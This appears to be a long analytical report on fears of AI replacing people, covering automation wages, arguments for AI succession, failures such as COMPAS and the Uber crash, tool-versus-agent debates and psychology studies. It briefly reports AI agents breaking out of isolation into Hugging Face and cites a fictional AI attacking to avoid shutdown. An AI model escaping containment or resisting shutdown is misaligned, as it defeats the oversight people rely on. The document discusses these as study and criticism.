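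David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which he published in 1817 to explain trade between countries, gives economists a standard reason to expect people to fare better. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because every hour she spent typing would be an hour not spent operating. By the same reasoning, machines that were better than people at everything would do the work in which their lead was greatest, and people would do the rest.

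The theory implies that people will still have work, but not that it will pay enough to live on. Suppose a machine costs $2 an hour and does as much work in that hour as a person does in five. An employer would then have no reason to pay a person more than $2 ÷ 5 = $0.40 an hour, or $3.20 for an eight-hour day, which is well below the cost of living in any rich country. Clark makes the same point about horses. Owners would have kept them all at work if their wage were low enough, but that wage would not have paid for their feed.

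The calculation changes when machine time is scarce. The surgeon's secretary is safe because the surgeon cannot be copied. If she could make copies of herself for $2 an hour, one of them would do the typing. Now suppose chip factories cannot keep up with demand, and drug companies will pay $200 for an hour of machine time. Anyone who wants a machine for bookkeeping must match that price. If the machine does five hours of a bookkeeper's work in one hour, the bookkeeper can compete by charging up to $40 an hour. The machine is as good at bookkeeping as before, but its time is now worth more to drug companies.

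But a price of $200 for something that costs $2 to supply will attract many new suppliers. As they build more machines, the price falls back towards $2, and the bookkeeper's wage falls with it. Comparative advantage protects her as long as something keeps machine time scarce, such as a chip shortage, a limit on electricity or a law.

The effect on people also depends on which resource is scarce. A shortage of computer chips raises what people can earn without raising the price of food, because people do not need chips to live. A shortage of electricity or land also raises the cost of living. If machine time is expensive because power is short, the bookkeeper can still charge $40, but she pays more for heating and for food from fields that could hold solar panels. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable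 even in a fast-growing economy.

The $0.40 limit applies only where the machine's work is the same as a person's. If someone earning $30 an hour has to spend six minutes checking what a human would take an hour to produce, the checking adds $3 and the limit rises to $3.40. The limit doesn't apply where customers want a person, as they may for a nurse, a priest or a football player. Such jobs could support many people, but only if enough customers could still afford to pay for them.

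Wages could also grow at first and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything, according to a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. While people are still necessary for some tasks, cheap machine output makes those tasks more valuable. Near the end, too many people compete for the few that remain. A decade of rising wages would fit the model, so the model is hard to test in advance. It also assumes that the share of tasks only people can do falls to zero by a fixed date. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises this sort of uninterrupted progress. If automation stopped at 90% of tasks, the rest might still pay well.

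Horses are a better guide to what could happen to wages than to what could happen to people, because a horse could not own shares in a tractor company or vote to tax tractors. A person whose labour is worth $0.40 an hour could live comfortably on dividends or a public income, if she had either. Replacement at work leads to something worse only if people also lose their property and political rights, so the argument about institutions matters more than the one about pay.

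### Those who would welcome successors

Some people who expect machines to replace humanity think this would be good. Moravec wrote in his later book *Robot* that people should give their robot children every advantage and bow out once they had nothing more to contribute. Hendrycks collects similar opinions from others in the field. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, the Google co-founder Larry Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, finds it consoling to be a small part of a universe that is becoming more complex.

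Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, has argued for succession most directly. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that digital intelligences or augmented humans will inevitably take over because humanity has no single authority that could decide otherwise, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He thought people could choose to see the machines as their offspring and take pride in them.

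Sutton treats his fourth reason as obvious, but it is the step that the arguments about goals, selection and institutions try to establish. Even if all four reasons were true, they would show only that succession is coming, not that people should hasten it.

The ethical case is better than the argument from inevitability. If thought, feeling and achievement make a life valuable, it is hard to see why they should count for less in silicon, and preferring one's own species can look like prejudice. But this is a reason to treat conscious machines well, which people could do without handing over the planet. The ethical case also depends on the machines being conscious, unlike those George Eliot's narrator imagined. Moravec's comparison with children has a further weakness, because parents do not normally expect their children to bring about the end of everyone else.

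Hendrycks argues that those who welcome succession confuse evolution with progress. Evolution has given people a taste for sugar that makes them ill and a tendency to distrust strangers, and it has given animals claws, venom and arms races. Machines shaped by the same pressures might fight one another indefinitely, which would be bad for them as well as for people. He also argues that haste makes no sense even for someone who wants machines to fill the universe. Slowing down would mean losing a few galaxies a year at worst, which is negligible compared with the risk of getting the successors wrong.

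## Narrow tools and autonomous agents, 2012 to 2026

Hendrycks and Sutton disagree about machines that nobody has built yet. Narrow tools are already used in courts, schools and cars, and their failures usually leave records that people can check.

### Four documented failures

Some US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 10, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, kept the exact calculation secret, so reporters at the news organisation ProPublica tested the scores. They used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida, and then checked which of them the police had arrested again.

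ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in May 2016, compares error rates for 7,214 defendants with at least two years of follow-up. Among those who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had scores of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had low scores.

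Northpointe replied that the scores meant the same thing for both groups. Of the people with scores of 5 or more, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants did reoffend. Both sides had their figures right, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. Her formula, with the letters simplified, is:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. If v and m are the same for two groups but p is higher in one, that group must have the higher false-positive rate.

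For example, suppose 510 of 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 390 of 1,000 in another. These are the rates for black and white defendants in the Florida data. Suppose also that a program flags 60% of the future reoffenders in each group, and that 60% of the people it flags in each group go on to reoffend. In the first group, it correctly flags 306 people and wrongly flags 204 of the 490 who would not reoffend, or 42%. In the second, it correctly flags 234 and wrongly flags 156 of 610, or 26%. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but people who would not reoffend are much more likely to be flagged in the first group.

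No program can avoid this while the groups reoffend at different rates, unless its predictions are perfect. Somebody therefore has to decide which kind of fairness matters more, and statistics can't settle that. The rates are also open to question, because ProPublica counted new arrests, and police may arrest some people more readily than others for the same behaviour. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found that a mistake in building the dataset had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely affected the false-positive and false-negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

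Northpointe disputed the analysis and did not release its calculations. The clearest official response came from the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which cited the investigation in a ruling that July. According to ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), the court let judges keep considering the scores at sentencing but required warnings about their limitations. Those warnings will have little effect if judges stop reading them. ProPublica had found that when only one of two defendants reoffended, COMPAS gave that defendant the higher score about 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

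The companies in the second case responded better. Joy Buolamwini, then a student at MIT, had trouble getting face-detection software to work on her face, and she made the problem the subject of her master's thesis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is male or female. The study used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist classified their skin types.

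| Product | Errors on all faces | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

The overall figures would have reassured most buyers, and the problem appeared only when the researchers divided the faces by both sex and skin type. To check whether poorer photographs from some African parliaments explained the gap, they also looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were good and skin types varied. The pattern was the same, and every face Microsoft's product got wrong there belonged to a darker-skinned woman. A likely cause was that developers had too few such faces to work with. In two existing sets of test photographs, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin.

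Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later in 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's product, which the first audit had left out, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. Publicity evidently led the named companies to improve their products but had much less effect on their competitors. IBM stopped selling general face-recognition software in 2020, and in 2022 Microsoft said it would withdraw the feature that guessed gender.

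Guessing someone's sex wrongly is usually only insulting. Buolamwini and Gebru were more concerned about related software that police use to identify suspects, because its mistakes can lead to arrests. Their experiment did not measure those mistakes.

The third case involved a death. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was 49 and was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US agency that investigates transport accidents reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. Its report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this sequence:

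- 5.6 seconds before impact, the system detected Herzberg. The car was travelling at 45 miles an hour, so it was still roughly 110 metres away.
- Over the next few seconds the system classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. It never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could only soften a crash, and to rely on the human operator instead.
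- About one second before impact, the operator looked up. Her phone had been streaming a television show.
- 0.02 seconds before impact, she began to steer.

Uber had not programmed the software to recognise jaywalkers, according to documents that investigators released in 2019 and Fortune (2019) reported on. Uber had also turned off Volvo's built-in emergency braking and cut the crew from two operators to one. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

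Only the operator faced criminal charges. NPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation in 2023, and that prosecutors had declined to charge the company. Her lawyer argued that with one person in the car, a crash was only a matter of time. He had a point, because people predictably get bored and inattentive when a machine nearly always works. Uber could also review video of its operators but rarely did. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and Volvo's braking, and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. Arizona's governor barred the company from testing in the state.

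A case from October 2025 shows that adding more people to check a tool's output is not always enough. Outside a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, a program that scans camera footage for guns flagged a 16-year-old student who was holding a crisp packet. The school system's security staff looked at the image, saw no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise this and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed police handcuffed the boy and searched him. The program's maker, Omnilert, said that the process had worked as intended, since the software only has to raise an alert for people to check. Local politicians asked for a review.

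### Whether AI can stay a tool

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that developers could avoid much of the danger from superintelligent machines by building them as tools. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on that danger and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes better than any person but only displays the best one with some alternatives and leaves the user to decide. An agent would do the same calculation and then start driving. Karnofsky thought that even very capable software could work like Google Maps, and that the institute had neglected this option.

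Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that route planning is a misleadingly easy case. A driver cares mostly about time and distance, which fit on a screen. A plan for curing a disease or reorganising an economy has far more consequences than anyone could read. The program could display only some of them, and selecting the right ones would require an accurate model of what people care about. Karnofsky's tool would therefore not avoid the problem of giving machines the right aims, though it would give people a chance to reject a plan.

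Gwern made a different objection in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that even if tools were safer, agents would beat them in the market, for two reasons. The first is speed. If a job has 200 steps and a machine takes two seconds for each, an agent finishes in under seven minutes. If a person spends 30 seconds approving each step, the job takes an hour and 47 minutes and occupies the person for nearly all of it. The second reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which experiment to run next, what data to look at and how long to think about a hard question, so it should become more capable than a system that waits for people to make those choices.

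The first reason is strong where mistakes are minor and reversible, but weaker where the harm from one bad step outweighs the time saved, as with a bank transfer or surgery. Firms have their own interest in keeping approval for those steps, although they may not consider harm to other people.

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought people could have very advanced AI without any single general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a large collection of separate services. One might translate documents, another design circuits and a third test the designs. Each would do a bounded job with limited time and computing power and then stop. Such services could also do the work of improving AI, so recursive improvement would not require a machine that rewrites itself. Drexler accepted that people could also build agents with broad, long-term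 goals, but he did not think they would need such agents to get the benefits of advanced AI.

His proposal partly answers Yudkowsky's objection, because a circuit tester needs to know very little about what people value. It doesn't remove Gwern's objection, because somebody still has to combine the services, and a firm that pays people to do so could save money by using an agent.

The most recent attempt is the "Scientist AI" proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which would have no goals and take no actions. One part of it would produce theories that might explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. It is meant to keep considering several theories when the evidence fits more than one, so that it is less likely to be confidently wrong. Besides helping with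 research, it could act as a safety check on agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and other software would block the action if that probability was too high.

A system that predicts the results of actions also has most of what an agent needs. Anyone could ask it which of a thousand possible actions would earn the most money, carry out the answer and ask again. The researchers recognise this danger, and technical design alone doesn't solve it. If the safety check is slow or blocks too many harmless actions, firms will also want to turn it off, as Uber did with Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

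By 2026 companies were selling agents that write and run code, search the web and operate other programs, so Gwern was right about where the market would go. That success does not make agents suitable for every job. Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents is now a setting in many coding agents, where the user chooses whether the agent asks permission before each command or carries on without asking. Having this choice is better than not having it, but a person who has approved the last hundred commands may not read the next one carefully.

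Drexler was right that products would combine separate components, since an agent often passes parts of a job to search engines, calculators and other copies of itself. But one general language model now does much of the work he expected specialised services to do, and it can move from translating a contract to negotiating one if someone asks. Bengio's Scientist AI remains a research programme. In 2025 he set up a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it, but the system would have to compete with agents that customers already use.

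### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the discussion gives too much weight to what machines can do. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which both changed almost everything. They call AI "normal" not because they think it is unimportant, but because they think people can control it by familiar methods and its effects will take decades to arrive.

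Narayanan and Kapoor describe technological change in stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations rearrange themselves around them. The last stage is usually the slowest. Factory owners who first bought electric motors gained little, because they put one large motor where the steam engine had been. The big gains came decades later, after factories had given each machine its own motor and redesigned their buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and banks to change even more slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators are watching. A new model may score much better on a legal examination without changing how a court operates.

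They also distinguish a system's abilities from its power, meaning what it can change in the world. People decide how much power to give it. A firm can restrict an agent's permissions, log its actions, require approval for large payments and install automatic cut-offs, much as engineers do with other dangerous equipment. On this view, machines could take control from people only after a long series of bad human decisions. As machines took over more tasks, a growing share of human work would be telling them what to do and supervising them.

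Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that build resilience, which means making society better able to absorb failures and attacks. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies. They argue that this would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power, so that one company's failure could affect everyone.

The blogger Scott Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), he replied that adoption was already much faster than the comparison with electricity suggests, because doctors and lawyers had begun asking chatbots for help without waiting for their institutions to approve. People can use a chatbot on a phone, without the wires and new factories that electricity required. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish occasional use from deep use. An employee who gets help with two emails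 a week counts as having adopted the technology, even if her employer has not reorganised anything.

The more serious objection is that AI companies can use their own models as soon as training finishes, whereas a hospital may take 20 years to trust a new system. If AI speeds up AI research enough, machines could improve a great deal before the rest of the economy has adopted the previous version. Slow adoption elsewhere would then give much less protection than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They answer that AI research also depends on experience outside the laboratory, since developers learn what to fix when real customers use their products. That seems likely for a system that handles insurance claims, but it is less convincing for one that writes code, because such a system can test its own work.

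"AI as Normal Technology" may also place too much confidence in ordinary controls. In 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated broke into Hugging Face. One failure doesn't refute the idea of isolating systems, but it suggests that the controls need more work than the word "normal" implies.

In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk* with three of the people behind *AI 2027*. Both camps agreed that the AI systems available at the time were a normal technology, and that a system able to do everything people can do would not be. They also agreed that nobody should hand critical systems over to autonomous AI any time soon. They still disagreed about how soon the stronger kind of system might arrive and whether it would arrive suddenly.

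### The charge of distraction

In June 2023, a few weeks after leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction, *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about that risk. The journal said that AI was already doing harm and that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, before ChatGPT's release, already worried that stories about superintelligence might draw attention away from pressing issues. A UK House of Lords report, cited in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, also called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

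*Big bang, low bar*, a response to the *Nature* editorial, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before people can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to study extinction, but it doesn't answer the complaint about attention, because someone can believe that both risks are real and still think one is discussed too much.

The charge contains several claims, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) addresses separately. One is that talk of extinction attracts investment by making AI sound powerful. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed both investors and people worried about extinction. Even if frightening talk did bring in money, critics would still have to show that the money made people neglect present harms.

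Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge on members of the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in all:

| Study | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | February | 3,000 in the US |
| 2 | May | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK |
| 3 | June | 4,800 in the US |

Participants in the main groups read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph. One group read about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about immediate harms such as bias, and another about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines differed in subject but not in style. Participants then rated statements about different risks. The first study asked how capable AI was of causing each harm. The researchers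 decided that this question mixed up likelihood and significance, so the second study asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how significant it would be. The third study asked all three questions.

The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce the corresponding ratings for immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first study and by a statistically insignificant 0.12 in the third. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

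In the second study, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, enough to produce some striking results by chance. After a correction for this, the drop just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051, against 0.05). The third study, which was larger, found a rise of 0.11 points that could easily be chance. A range calculated from its p-value runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but one as large as in the second study looks unlikely.

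The experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that hearing about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. But they measured what people said just after reading a few headlines, and years of news coverage might work differently. Participants could also rate both risks nine out of ten, whereas a parliamentary committee must divide its hearings between them and a foundation must divide its budget. An experiment on the public cannot show how lawmakers or funders make those choices. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

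To answer this question, researchers would need to compare budgets, hearings and laws before and after 2023. They would also need to estimate what would have happened if nobody had mentioned extinction, which is very difficult. The European Union's AI Act, for example, shows that one law can cover both hiring software and general models that might pose risks to society as a whole, but a critic can always reply that the rules on hiring would have been stricter if legislators had not spent months on the rest.

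Campaigners on extinction risk may have reason to talk more about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the threat with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend speaking about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, campaigning on either concern may build support for the other, even while the two compete for research money.

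The charge was still current in September 2026. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic called the debate about whether AI would kill everyone largely beside the point. He argued that people fixated on a future machine smarter than themselves were forgetting the damage from error-ridden machines already in use, including in schools and in war, though he did not object to investigating rogue agents or superintelligence. In academic work, the 2026 review of anthropomorphism cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for the view that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

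Marcetic's main example fits both concerns. He retells a CNN report that a US military analyst used a chatbot to help write an intelligence report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot invented a cargo of parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to board the ship. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked into the report and cancelled the operation. The chatbot had no goal and only produced text, so this was a tool failing, but it could have led to fighting between two nuclear powers. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had argued that present systems could add to the risk of extinction indirectly, by making other dangers worse. The ship incident would be a clear example if accurate, but Marcetic's account is second-hand, and the claim that AI "almost started a war" comes from one source he doesn't name.

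## The psychology of the fear, 2012 to 2026

Few people who fear replacement by machines have read Omohundro or Bostrom, but many more have felt uneasy watching a lifelike robot or a film about one. The fear could therefore be a quirk of human psychology that reveals little about machines. Since 2012 researchers have tested several psychological explanations, mostly in small experiments that measured what people said a few minutes after seeing a picture or reading a text.

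### Machines that seem to feel

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as the robots look more human, but find robots that look almost human unsettling. Researchers call this drop in liking the uncanny valley. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) proposed that a humanlike face is unsettling because it suggests a mind. They distinguished experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain and fear, from agency, the capacity to plan and act.

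In their first experiment, they recruited 120 people in subway stations and dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and showed them 12 seconds of video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its lifelike face and others saw only the wiring at its back. Those who saw the face felt more uneasy, averaging 1.77 against 1.32 on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). They also thought Kaspar was more capable of feeling, but no more capable of planning. Neither group was very uneasy. The experimenters also knew which video each person was watching, so they may have influenced the answers.

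In the second experiment, Gray and Wegner showed no face and instead gave 45 people one of three descriptions of a supercomputer. Unease averaged 1.22 when the computer was described as very powerful and 1.36 when it could plan ahead and act independently, a difference small enough to be chance. When the computer could feel hunger, fear and other emotions, unease averaged 3.27. In a third experiment, 44 people read about a man. He unsettled them more if he could not feel pain, pleasure or fear (2.88) than if he could not plan (1.98) or was "quite normal" (1.88). People seem to expect humans to have feelings and machines to lack them, and to dislike exceptions to either expectation.

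These results count against the idea that the uncanny valley explains the fear of replacement. A computer that feels hunger but cannot act is no threat. One that plans ahead and acts independently is much closer to the machine that Omohundro and Bostrom worried about, yet it hardly bothered the people who read about it. The samples were small, though, and Gray and Wegner accept that the uncanny valley has other causes. Monkeys show it too, which suggests that it doesn't always depend on beliefs about minds.

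### Rivals for identity and resources

People may also dislike humanlike machines because these make being human seem less special. Social psychologists have found that members of a group often become defensive when another group seems too similar to their own. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, in *Blurring human-machine distinctions* (2016), tested whether people react to robots the same way.

In their first study, 182 people looked online at photographs of one type of robot: mechanical robots, such as a robot snake; humanoids, with a roughly human shape but obvious machinery; or androids, built to pass for people. They then used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with four statements, including that the robot seemed to lessen the value of human existence and that it would soon control humans. Average agreement was 3.23 for androids, 2.62 for humanoids and 2.19 for mechanical robots.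 Since 4 meant neither agreeing nor disagreeing, people tended to disagree with the statements even about androids.

How human the robots looked statistically accounted for the differences between the three types, but how much feeling people attributed to them did not. This need not contradict Gray and Wegner, because the two teams measured different reactions, and a robot can be creepy without seeming harmful to humanity. The wording of the questions may also explain part of the link with appearance, since one of the three items measuring human appearance was phrased as a complaint: "I think the robot looks too much like a human".

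In a second study, 51 students, 49 of them women, rated all three types. They thought androids did most to blur the line between humans and machines, and this opinion accounted for their greater concern about the damage androids might do to humans.

Looking human may make a robot more threatening only when it also competes with people. Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, showed 311 Americans a documentary-style video that included an interview with either an android modelled on its own engineer or a humanoid that nobody would mistake for a person. In some versions, the robot and the narrator said that such robots could outperform people at tasks including tennis, weight-lifting and chess, while in others they said only that the robots could do these tasks. The android made robots seem more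 threatening than the humanoid did, but only in the versions that claimed robots could outperform people.

In *Can we control it?* (2017), Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck instead showed some Americans robots that could supposedly disregard human commands, and showed others robots that could only follow them. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to human uniqueness. They were also more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped explain this opposition, but worries about jobs, resources and safety were often more important.

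This result is closer to the fear of replacement than anything Gray and Wegner found. It also looks less like a quirk, because someone who has just heard that a machine can ignore orders has good reason to think it more dangerous. The result may also explain why the planning supercomputer left people calm, since nothing in its description suggested that it would disobey.

### Four hopes and four fears

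Most people have never dealt with robots like these, so their ideas about robots come largely from news and fiction. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: a much longer life | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
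| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: having one's desires fulfilled | Alienation: people becoming redundant to one another |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: machines turning against people |

A woman who hopes to escape death by replacing her failing organs, and eventually her brain, with machinery may fear that whoever wakes up will not be her. A man who finds a perfect companion in a chatbot may stop needing his friends, and they may stop needing him if they have chatbots too.

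A machine that does all of a bookkeeper's work gives her a life of ease if she keeps her income and makes her obsolete if she loses it. Income is not the only factor, though, because the idle people in *R.U.R.* have plenty of goods and are still superfluous. The fear of obsolescence includes being replaced at work, but it also includes having nothing useful to do, which a public income would not fix.

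Dominance and uprising are closest to what this report calls replacement in control. An army may want weapons that find targets and fight without waiting for orders, but those abilities would make the weapons formidable if they turned on it. In a Cambridge lecture, Dihal made the more general point that people's hopes for intelligent machines require the machines to have humanlike qualities, which would also give them enough autonomy to refuse.

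According to Cave and Dihal, control connects each hope with its fear. This explains the fear of uprising well, but it obscures the question of who is in control. The people an army wants to dominate have reason to fear its weapons even if it never loses control of them.

Three hundred works are good evidence of what writers have imagined, but they can't show whether the stories created readers' fears or reflected fears readers already had. Cave and Dihal argue that such ideas can influence how people develop and regulate AI even when they have little to do with the real technology.

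### Film plots and researchers' scenarios

In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer network called Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends a robot with human skin to kill its victims. Researchers' scenarios rarely need robot bodies. A system that could break into computers, move money and persuade people could do great harm from a data centre, although it would still need people or machines to keep the power on.

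Film machines also tend to hate people or want revenge, as the leaders of Čapek's robots do. Wiener's war machine hates nobody and pursues victory exactly as its programmers defined it. A film also needs a contest that the audience can follow and the heroes might win. The gradual scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe has no enemy to fight, and many of the people who bring it about make decisions that seem sensible to them.

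These differences have led some critics to dismiss the subject as science fiction, but some stories come closer to the researchers' arguments. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet attacks because its operators try to switch it off, which is the motive Omohundro gave his chess robot. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots ordered to protect people from harm forbid them to do anything risky, a clear case of a machine following a badly chosen goal. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people depend on a machine they no longer understand well enough to repair. The story has no villain, and its characters' fate resembles passive loss of control.

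People still often picture AI as a robot. *Scary Robots* (Cave and Coughlan, 2019), a nationally representative UK survey, found that 42% of people could give a plausible definition of AI and 25% thought it meant robots. Someone who tells an interviewer that AI is frightening may therefore be thinking of a robot soldier rather than a program that approves loans.

### Wording and argument

Critics of the way people talk about AI often blame the fear on words such as "thinks", "decides" and "hallucinates", which make a program sound like a person. If they are right, plainer descriptions should reduce the fear. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 718 people in the United States.

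The researchers took published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to watch or buy, and edited each into two versions with the same content. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred only to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of one version. The questions covered 13 outcomes, including who is responsible for harm, whether people risk losing control of AI, and whether AI will replace human workers.

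The wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, how AI would compare with human teachers. The result for loss of control was less clear for language models alone. Years of reading that machines "think" might have more effect than a single session, so the study doesn't show that wording never matters. But it is evidence against the idea that people would stop worrying if journalists chose different verbs.

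Another 97 people read articles that explicitly warned of catastrophe, and afterward they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The first result is more secure because the researchers asked the same question before and after. They asked different questions about testing each time, and this part of the analysis had no comparison group, so some of that change may come from the questions. The articles did not clearly increase the specific fears of losing control to machines or being replaced by them. The evidence on loss of control was inconclusive, and opinions about the replacement of workers hardly changed.

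A live argument had a clearer effect on people who had chosen to hear it. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments, including that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

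Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times. Their median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer twice. People who had heard only a little about the subject changed most. Nine of these 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

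This was an unusual audience. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People who attend a talk about a book with that title are probably more worried than most, or at least more interested. Some may also have felt they ought to give higher answers after the talk, although the poll was anonymous. The two researchers were the speaker and the moderator, and they did not check whether anyone still held the new opinion a month later.

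The newcomers may have reacted as they did because they heard good arguments for the first time, or because they heard one confident speaker and lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong. The experts' reaction fits the second explanation slightly better, but two people changing their minds is weak evidence.

### Differences between countries

Fear of AI in particular jobs varies by country, though it should be similar everywhere if it came mainly from how human minds react to machines. *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, a paper by Mengchen Dong and colleagues in *American Psychologist*, reports a survey of 10,000 people, 500 in each of 20 countries, about AI working as doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and lowest in Turkey,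 Japan and China. People in almost every country feared AI judges most and AI journalists least.

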